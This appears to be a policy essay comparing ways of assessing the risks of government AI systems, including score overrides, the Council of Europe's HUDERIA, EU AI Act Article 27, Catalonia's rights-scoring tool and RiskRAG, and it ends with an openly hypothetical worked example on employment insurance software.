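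The usual explanation is that a questionnaire applies the same criteria to everyone. *Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, 2020), a study of federal supervision in the United States, notes that without such criteria, professionals often have to rely on their own beliefs. But the question isn't settled. *Betting Against the Odds*, another study of overrides for convicted adults, calls overrides important but largely understudied. Its review of earlier research notes that scores usually predict better than unaided judgement but have well-known shortcomings, which led some researchers to prefer structured professional judgement.

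### Why the comparison is limited

Police and courts don't record every crime, but they record enough reoffending for researchers to compare two sets of predictions. Most harm from AI systems isn't recorded this way. If an assessor raised the employment insurance software to Level II, nobody could look up five years later how many claimants it had underpaid, unless the department had recalculated their files. An office that tried to copy the criminal justice studies would mostly be counting the harms that somebody had happened to notice.

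Another difference is that researchers have repeatedly tested the criminal justice tools against actual reoffending, while the weights in Canada's AIA are officials' judgements. A reviewer who overrides the AIA's level is therefore replacing one judgement with another, and may know much more about the particular system than the officials who set the weights. The finding that overrides make a well-tested score worse doesn't show that they would do the same to an untested one.

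The consequences of a wrong override also differ. A person wrongly moved to a high-risk group may face closer supervision or lose a chance of release. A system wrongly moved from Level I to Level II gets an unnecessary peer review. Nobody loses their liberty, but the department loses time and money, and clients may wait longer for a useful service.

The criminal justice studies are still a useful warning about how people use this kind of power. Officers used it often, nearly always in the same direction, and differently for different groups. AI reviewers might likewise raise the risk level of any system that had been in the news and not raise it for less attention-getting ones, regardless of how much harm each could do.

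### Raise freely, lower with published reasons

One possible rule is that reviewers may raise a level whenever they think it necessary, but may lower it only if they publish their reasons. The case for raising freely comes partly from the costs. Suppose a close study costs $50,000, and finding a serious harm before launch saves $500,000. With a study that detects 80% of harms, a close look is worth the money whenever the chance of serious harm is above

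50,000 / (0.8 × 500,000) = 12.5%.

A reviewer should therefore raise the level at odds of one in eight, long before concluding that the system is probably harmful.

The same calculation would justify lowering a level when the chance of harm was clearly below 12.5%, but lowering is more dangerous in practice. Departments want lower levels, and in Canada they choose the reviewer, so most of the pressure will be to lower them. A mistaken reduction is also harder to catch, because it cancels the close study that would have exposed it, whereas a mistaken increase leads to a study that finds nothing. If the reviewer's reasons for lowering a level are published, a claimant or a rival expert could point out what the reviewer overlooked.

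The rule would help with the 30 harmful systems in the example only if someone read the forms of systems with low scores. Reading a form takes much less time than studying a system closely. At 40 minutes for a 20-page form, reading all 750 would take 500 hours, or about 67 working days. Whoever did this should not work for the departments concerned. The Secretariat could do it, but it also helps departments fill in their forms, so a separate office could more easily disagree with them.

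Reviewers might also raise too many risk levels. If they raised low scores at the rate Ontario's officers did, they would send about 109 of the 750 low-scoring systems for close study, increasing the work by 44%. If they chose those systems no better than chance, they would find three or four more harms, the same number per system studied as a random check.

Officials can use the random checks to test this. If close study found harm in 15% of the systems that reviewers had raised and in only 3% of those chosen at random, the reviewers would be noticing something that the questionnaire missed. If the two rates were similar, the government should spend the money on a larger random sample, which would at least give it a better estimate of what it was missing. To make the comparison, reviewers would have to record a sentence or two about why they raised each level. Those notes would also help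 officials write new questions, since the questionnaire should cover any reason that kept coming up.

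## Putting fixed questions and contextual judgement in one assessment

Some designs use fixed questions and contextual judgement together to reach a single result, rather than having a reviewer override a score. The questions determine which subjects assessors must cover, and people who know the setting judge what the answers mean. The designs differ mainly in who makes that judgement and what happens when people disagree with it.

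### The Council of Europe's method

The most detailed design comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states. Its method, HUDERIA, covers risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. HUDERIA grew out of *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework*, a proposal submitted in September 2021 by the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. The finished guidance, *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026), is voluntary for governments and companies. The method has four stages.

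The context-based risk analysis comes first. A team with mixed expertise describes the system's purpose, its data and the people it may affect. The team then works through a list of risk factors, which are circumstances that make harm more likely without necessarily causing it. Ten questions cover the setting, 16 cover design and development, and others cover deployment. Several would suit the employment insurance software. One is about whether the team has relied on accuracy alone, which is the weakness of the analyst's 90% success rate. Another is about flaws in the process that the software replaces.

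Next, the team maps possible harms. For public benefits, the guidance lists seven areas of concern, including property, social protection, equality and children. The team considers each harm's scale (how serious it is), scope (how many people it affects and for how long), reversibility and probability separately for each affected group. A mistake that is trivial for most clients but disastrous for a few therefore gets two ratings, whereas a respondent filling in Canada's form would have to choose one.

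The analysis ends with triage and a set of "zero questions" about whether anyone should build the system at all. The team considers, for example, whether an existing process would solve the problem better, and whether there are enough staff and money to control the risks.

The next stage is stakeholder engagement. The team identifies the people most at risk and those with the least influence over the design. Its members also reflect on how their backgrounds limit what they notice. For example, a team of salaried economists might realise that none of them has ever waited for a benefit payment. The team then sets objectives, chooses a way to involve people and carries it out.

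This stage is optional, and the team decides how much engagement to do based partly on its own risk analysis. This is a serious weakness because if the analysis overlooked a harm, the team may decide it doesn't need to talk to the people who could have pointed it out.

The risk and impact assessment begins with an open question about how each harm could happen. The team then uses what it has learned to rate scale, scope, reversibility and probability again. A team that has traced, step by step, how a claimant loses money has better grounds for a rating than one that starts with a list of four options.

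Finally, the team writes a mitigation plan. The guidance ranks four responses: avoid the harm, reduce it, restore people to their earlier position, or compensate them. For the employment insurance software, officers could avoid some errors by handling the files that the model most often gets wrong. Paying claimants the missing money later would be restoration. The plan names who is responsible for each measure, and the team can return to the zero questions before going ahead. The team should also reassess the system when laws or social conditions change, whereas Canada requires an unscheduled update only when the system itself changes.

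### One set of ratings, several answers

HUDERIA sets out its stages and questions in advance, but teams may reorder or skip them. The guidance lets public authorities or the project team decide how to combine the ratings. This differs greatly from the original plan, which a 2022 Council of Europe document described as a methodology with "clear, concrete and objective criteria" and a uniform approach.

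The choice of method can determine the result. Suppose a team rates a harm from 1 to 4 on each of the four variables. The harm is very serious (4) and very hard to reverse (4), but it affects few people (1) and is unlikely (1).

| Way of combining the ratings | Result | How it would look |
|---|---|---|
| Take the average | 2.5 out of 4 | Moderate |
| Multiply them | 16 out of 256 | Very low |
| Take the highest | 4 out of 4 | Very high |

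The guidance suggests that a method may account for grave harms to small groups, but it doesn't specify how, or whose view prevails if claimants think a harm is serious and the project team doesn't. Guidance for 46 countries with different laws has to be somewhat flexible, but a team under pressure to launch could choose the calculation method after seeing the ratings.

While the method was being planned, ECNL and Data & Society, two organisations that study accountability for AI, warned that it would take significant work to develop, test and implement. Some of that work remains, as the April 2026 edition lists the detailed materials for stakeholder engagement as still to come.

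### Europe's legal duty

Article 27 of the European Union's AI Act requires some organisations to carry out a similar assessment. Public bodies and private providers of public services must do so for most kinds of high-risk AI system they use. The requirement also covers companies that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance.

The current text, reproduced in RGPD's *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems*, lists what these organisations must describe before they first use a system:

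- the process in which they will use it
- how long and how often they will use it
- the groups of people it is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to those groups
- how people will oversee it
- what they will do if the harm happens, including how they will handle complaints

These headings are fixed, and the organisation decides what to write under them. It must send the results to a market surveillance authority, the regulator that checks compliance, but Article 27 doesn't require it to wait for approval or to consult affected people. In similar cases, the organisation can rely on an earlier assessment or one by the system's provider. This saves work, but a provider that sells the same software to 50 towns probably knows little about each town's benefits office.

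The duty has not yet taken effect. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union amended the Act in July 2026 through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). According to an online guide also titled *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the amendments came into force on 27 July and postponed the rules for this group of high-risk uses by 16 months. Organisations must comply with Article 27 from 2 December 2027.

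The amendments also changed how the assessment relates to the older data protection assessment. The previous wording, quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27*, required the new assessment to "complement" the older one where they overlapped. An organisation can now refer to the relevant parts of its data protection assessment or copy them in. That should reduce duplication, which matters when DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, a Catalan form combining both assessments, runs to 64 pages. But a paragraph written about data security may not help anyone judge the harm of wrongly refusing someone a benefit.

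The EU's AI Office is writing a template questionnaire to go with the article. According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, it published a draft on 16 November 2026 and will take comments until 15 January 2027. It also invited organisations to test the draft on their own systems. Organisations will have to use the final template, and an online tool will help them fill it in.

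### The Catalan model

Catalonia's data protection authority already has a working method for scoring AI's impact on fundamental rights. It presented the method to the Catalan parliament in January 2025, after a working group led by Alessandro Mantelero, a law professor at the Polytechnic University of Turin, had applied it to four real cases. The university said these cases showed that assessors could avoid long checklists (Rijo, 2026, *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*). In October 2026 the authority released free software that takes an organisation through the steps.

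The organisation describes the system and selects the rights it could affect. It gives four ratings for each right, plans its safeguards, and then works out the residual risk, meaning the risk that would remain with the safeguards in place. The ratings build on the method that Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, developed for assessing likelihood and severity:

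| Rating | What the assessor judges | What it contributes to |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | How likely the harm is | Likelihood |
| Exposure | How many of the people concerned it could reach | Likelihood |
| Gravity | How badly it would interfere with the right | Severity |
| Effort | How hard it would be to overcome or reverse | Severity |

Each rating has four levels, from low to very high. One table combines probability and exposure into likelihood, another combines gravity and effort into severity, and a third combines likelihood and severity into a risk level for the right being assessed. Because the tables are fixed, the organisation can't decide afterwards how to combine the ratings, whereas it could under HUDERIA. But it still chooses which rights to assess and how to rate them, so much of the assessment still depends on its judgement.

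In May 2026, Mantelero gave similar advice to EU-funded researchers in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*. The note's method uses four levels of likelihood and severity for each right, but no numerical scores or averaging across rights, as Rijo (2026) explains in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*.

The rule against averaging keeps low scores from hiding a very high one, which is one of the worst problems with adding points. Suppose a system poses a very high risk to one right and a low risk to four others. On a scale from 1 (low) to 4 (very high), its average would be (4 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 5 = 1.6, which is closer to "medium" than to "very high". The hypothetical medicine program that reached only Level I on Canada's form would get a very high rating for severity, however little personal data it used.

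The Catalan software runs on the organisation's own computer and makes no remote connections. A team could therefore try several sets of ratings in private and keep the most convenient one, as it could with Canada's online form. The authority warns that the results depend on what the organisation enters.

### Answers that allow a range of scores

Another way to combine the methods is to have each fixed answer limit the range of possible scores. MediaLaws' *Pre-deployment Questionnaire*, designed for organisations covered by the AI Act, does this. If a system only gives extra information to a person who makes the decision, the team must choose a risk level of 1 or 2. If the decision relies on the system but a person can override it, the team chooses a level from 5 to 10. Each rating has a space for a comment.

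Some answers stop the assessment. Under the MediaLaws rule, a team that has not analysed its data for bias must suspend the questionnaire. On Canada's form, a team that doesn't know an answer should choose the lowest score, so it has much less reason to find out.

However, the ranges are often too wide to limit anyone's judgement. A team that has analysed its data for bias can choose any level from 1 to 10. In the section on human oversight, suppose officers can override a system and stop it, have training and technical guidelines, and can get help with problems. The permitted levels for the four questions are then 5–10, 1–10, 1–4 and 1. If the section's result were the average, two teams could follow the rules and report risks of 2 and 6.25 for the same system.

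Publishing examples for each level would help narrow that gap, as would requiring an outside reviewer to agree to the rating. The questionnaire does have one safeguard against stale judgements, because the team must complete a new version from scratch after launch.

### A template and a meeting with patients

In 2022, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, designed an assessment for teams applying to use medical images from a planned national collection. Applicants would complete a template about the possible effects of their project, discuss those effects at a workshop with patients and members of the public, and revise the assessment in response. A committee would consider the revised assessment when deciding whether to give them the data.

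The template makes applicants prepare before they meet anyone, and the patients can raise harms that the template doesn't cover. This design differs from San José's residents' meetings because it has a committee that controls access that the applicants need. Applicants therefore have a reason to answer objections, and the committee can settle a disagreement by refusing access.

England's National Health Service announced a trial of the process in February 2022, but the announcement couldn't show whether the workshops would change projects or access decisions. Researchers could test this by comparing each template before and after its workshop, then checking whether the committee treated projects with unresolved objections differently.

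The design would also be hard to copy where nobody outside the project controls the data. Employment and Social Development Canada, for example, already has its claimants' records, so the Treasury Board would have to withhold something else from the department's software projects, such as funding or permission to launch.

### Choosing questions for each project

Officials could instead ask everyone the same core questions and add others for each sector or project. They could draw on the 245 questions in Lee, Perera and colleagues' *Responsible AI Question Bank* (2024). The team collected 382 questions from five existing frameworks, including Canada's AIA, then merged and revised them and added others to cover the EU's AI Act and an international management standard.

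The question bank has one main question for each of eight principles, such as fairness and accountability. The more detailed questions are divided into three levels, for executives, managers and technical staff. For example, an executive might be asked whether users can understand a system's results, and a developer whether the team looked for the simplest suitable model. Each question is also assigned to a stage of development.

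The researchers tested an early version on eight scientific projects at an Australian research organisation in 2023. They studied each project and selected three to five questions per principle, or 24 to 40 in total. They then held 90-minute interviews with the project leads and often other staff. Introductions and closing remarks took ten minutes, which left only about two to three minutes per question. A few months later, they returned with more detailed questions about the risks they had found.

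The questions led some people to think of new problems. For example, the leader of a drug discovery project had not considered who would own chemical formulas stored in university repositories. But participants complained that there were sometimes too many questions and that some didn't fit their project's stage. Lee and colleagues responded by linking the questions to stages of development.

These results show that the method can work, but the researchers who designed the questions also chose which ones to ask and ran the interviews. A department choosing its own questions might leave out the awkward ones. The question bank is also uneven. It has 57 questions on accountability and only four on contestability (people's ability to challenge a decision), so an assessor who picked questions at random would usually pick none on contestability.

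In a later project, Lee and colleagues worked with investors to select 42 questions for assessing companies. They recognised that yes-or-no questions could encourage box-ticking, so they added metrics. For instance, a company that says it reports serious incidents would also give the number it has reported. This makes an unsupported "yes" easier to spot, although a low number could mean either few incidents or poor reporting.

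A government using sector questions should keep them separate from the common core. It could then compare all systems on the core answers and compare systems in the same sector, such as hiring tools, on the sector answers. Someone other than the developer should choose which sector's questions apply. Otherwise, the developer of a system that screens job applicants for a hospital could choose the hiring or healthcare questions, whichever were easier.

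### Fixing the procedure instead

Skoric and colleagues instead suggest fixing the rules for the process but leaving its content open. Under a scheme like this, a regulator could require a department to meet affected people before signing a contract, publish what they said and answer each objection in writing. The people at the meeting would decide what to discuss.

A fixed list of questions and a fixed procedure protect against different failures. A question about privacy ensures that somebody considers privacy, even if nobody at the meeting cares about it. The procedure can require outsiders to attend the meeting, which matters when the form has no question about their concerns. An inspector can easily check for an answer on the form or minutes of the meeting, but neither would show whether the department took the matter seriously.

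The procedure can settle disagreements by naming a person to decide them. Without such a rule, a department could hold every required meeting, acknowledge every objection without addressing it, and launch the system unchanged.

### Letting software draft the risks

Software could reduce the work of contextual assessment by suggesting harms for a particular use. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) built *RiskRAG*, a tool that drafts risk reports for AI models, because developers rarely write such reports. They examined about 461,000 model cards, the public descriptions that accompany AI models on the Hugging Face website, and found that only 14% had a section related to risk. Of those sections, 96% duplicated another card's.

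RiskRAG takes a description of a model and searches 2,672 model cards with original risk sections and 649 real incidents for the closest matches. The language model GPT-4o then rewrites the retrieved risks in a standard form, connects them to four likely uses of the model and adds possible safeguards. RiskRAG ranks risks higher if they apply to more of those uses or have already caused harm.

The researchers developed the report's format with 16 AI developers over five rounds. They then asked 50 developers to use it to argue for a model for a hiring application, and 74% preferred it to an ordinary model card. In the final study, 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals each chose between two models for tasks in the media industry. The reports led people to give better reasons for their choices and to be more cautious.

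That is encouraging, because an assessor with a blank page may not think of anything. But people can like a report and still fail to notice what it leaves out. The tool draws on what developers and journalists have written, so it is unlikely to include a harm that neither group has written about. It would also rank a risk near the bottom if the risk applied to only one of the four uses and had never made the news, even if it were the most serious risk for the people affected by that use.

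Assessors may also accept the draft because it looks complete. Models newer than GPT-4o would probably write better drafts, but a more convincing draft could be harder to question. The simplest precaution is for assessors to write their own list of harms before they see the software's.

Researchers could test whether a draft discourages assessors from thinking for themselves. They would remove one serious, known harm from the draft, give it to half of the assessors, and give the rest a blank page. If 60% of those with a blank page found the missing harm but only 30% of those with the draft did, the draft would be having that effect. The researchers should also count the other harms each group found, because the draft might still help assessors find several others.

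### The employment insurance software, assessed both ways

A combined assessment of the employment insurance software could use a scored form, a short study with claimants and the Catalan model's separate ratings for each right. All the findings and figures below are invented, except the software's published score and the average loss of $900.

The department begins with the form. The software scores 30 points, which puts it at Level I and would normally end the inquiry. But the form also has a factual question about whether the department can close a file that no officer has read. The answer is "yes", which under this design requires a closer study whatever the score.

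The form also requires an error count. Officers recalculate a random 1,000 of the 80,000 files that the software would close and find that 20 claimants (2%) were owed money, which implies about 1,600 in all. An outside checker notices the contradiction about connections to other IT systems and makes the department correct it.

The team then meets claimants and the officers who take their calls. The officers have noticed that people who held several short jobs often ring about missing money. To test this impression, the team divides the sample by number of jobs. People with several jobs account for 100 of the 1,000 files and ten of the 20 errors. Their error rate is 10%, compared with about 1.1% for everyone else. The team checks a larger sample of both groups and gets similar rates.

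The team got its sample from the fixed questions, and the officers gave it a reason to divide that sample. The team would have reported 2% if the form had not asked about short jobs, and only a suspicion if it had relied on meetings alone.

Next, a panel rates the risk to each right. Its members are two people from the department, an outside expert and a representative of claimants.

| Right | Rating from the form | Rating after the study | Reason |
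|---|---|---|---|
| Social protection | Medium | High | Claimants can't ask for money they don't know they are owed |
| Equality | Low | High | People with several jobs face nine times the error rate |
| Privacy | Medium | Medium | The study found nothing new |

The social protection rating rises mainly because of effort, since a missed payment is easy to correct only if the claimant asks. The fixed list was useful because it required the panel to rate privacy, which nobody at the meetings had mentioned.

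The department's members object to the high rating for equality, arguing that the software doesn't use sex, race or disability. The claimants' representative replies that women and recent immigrants are more likely to hold several short jobs. Under the panel's rules, the higher rating stands unless a senior official outside the project publishes reasons for lowering it. The official asks for evidence about who holds these jobs, finds that it supports the representative's claim, and keeps the rating.

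The official then compares three ways to proceed. Each letter costs $1 and a quarter of the people who are owed money respond, as in the earlier example. An officer's check costs $15 and finds every error. The average loss is $900 in both groups.

| Option | Cost | Money returned to claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Close all 80,000 files without notice | $0 | $0 |
| Close them all and send letters | $80,000 | $360,000 |
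| Have officers check the 8,000 files of people with several jobs, and send letters to the other 72,000 | $192,000 | $900,000 |

The official chooses the last option. Officers find the 800 errors among people with several jobs, and letters help another 200 people. The other 600 still lose a total of $540,000, so the panel lowers the rating for social protection only to medium. It lowers the rating for equality to low because the software no longer closes the files it was most likely to get wrong.

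The official allows the department to launch the software on those terms and publishes the ratings, the objection and the reply to it. Officers must check another 1,000 closed files every year and whenever Parliament changes the benefit rules. They can expect to find about 11 errors. If they find more than 20, the department must stop closing files automatically until the panel has met again.
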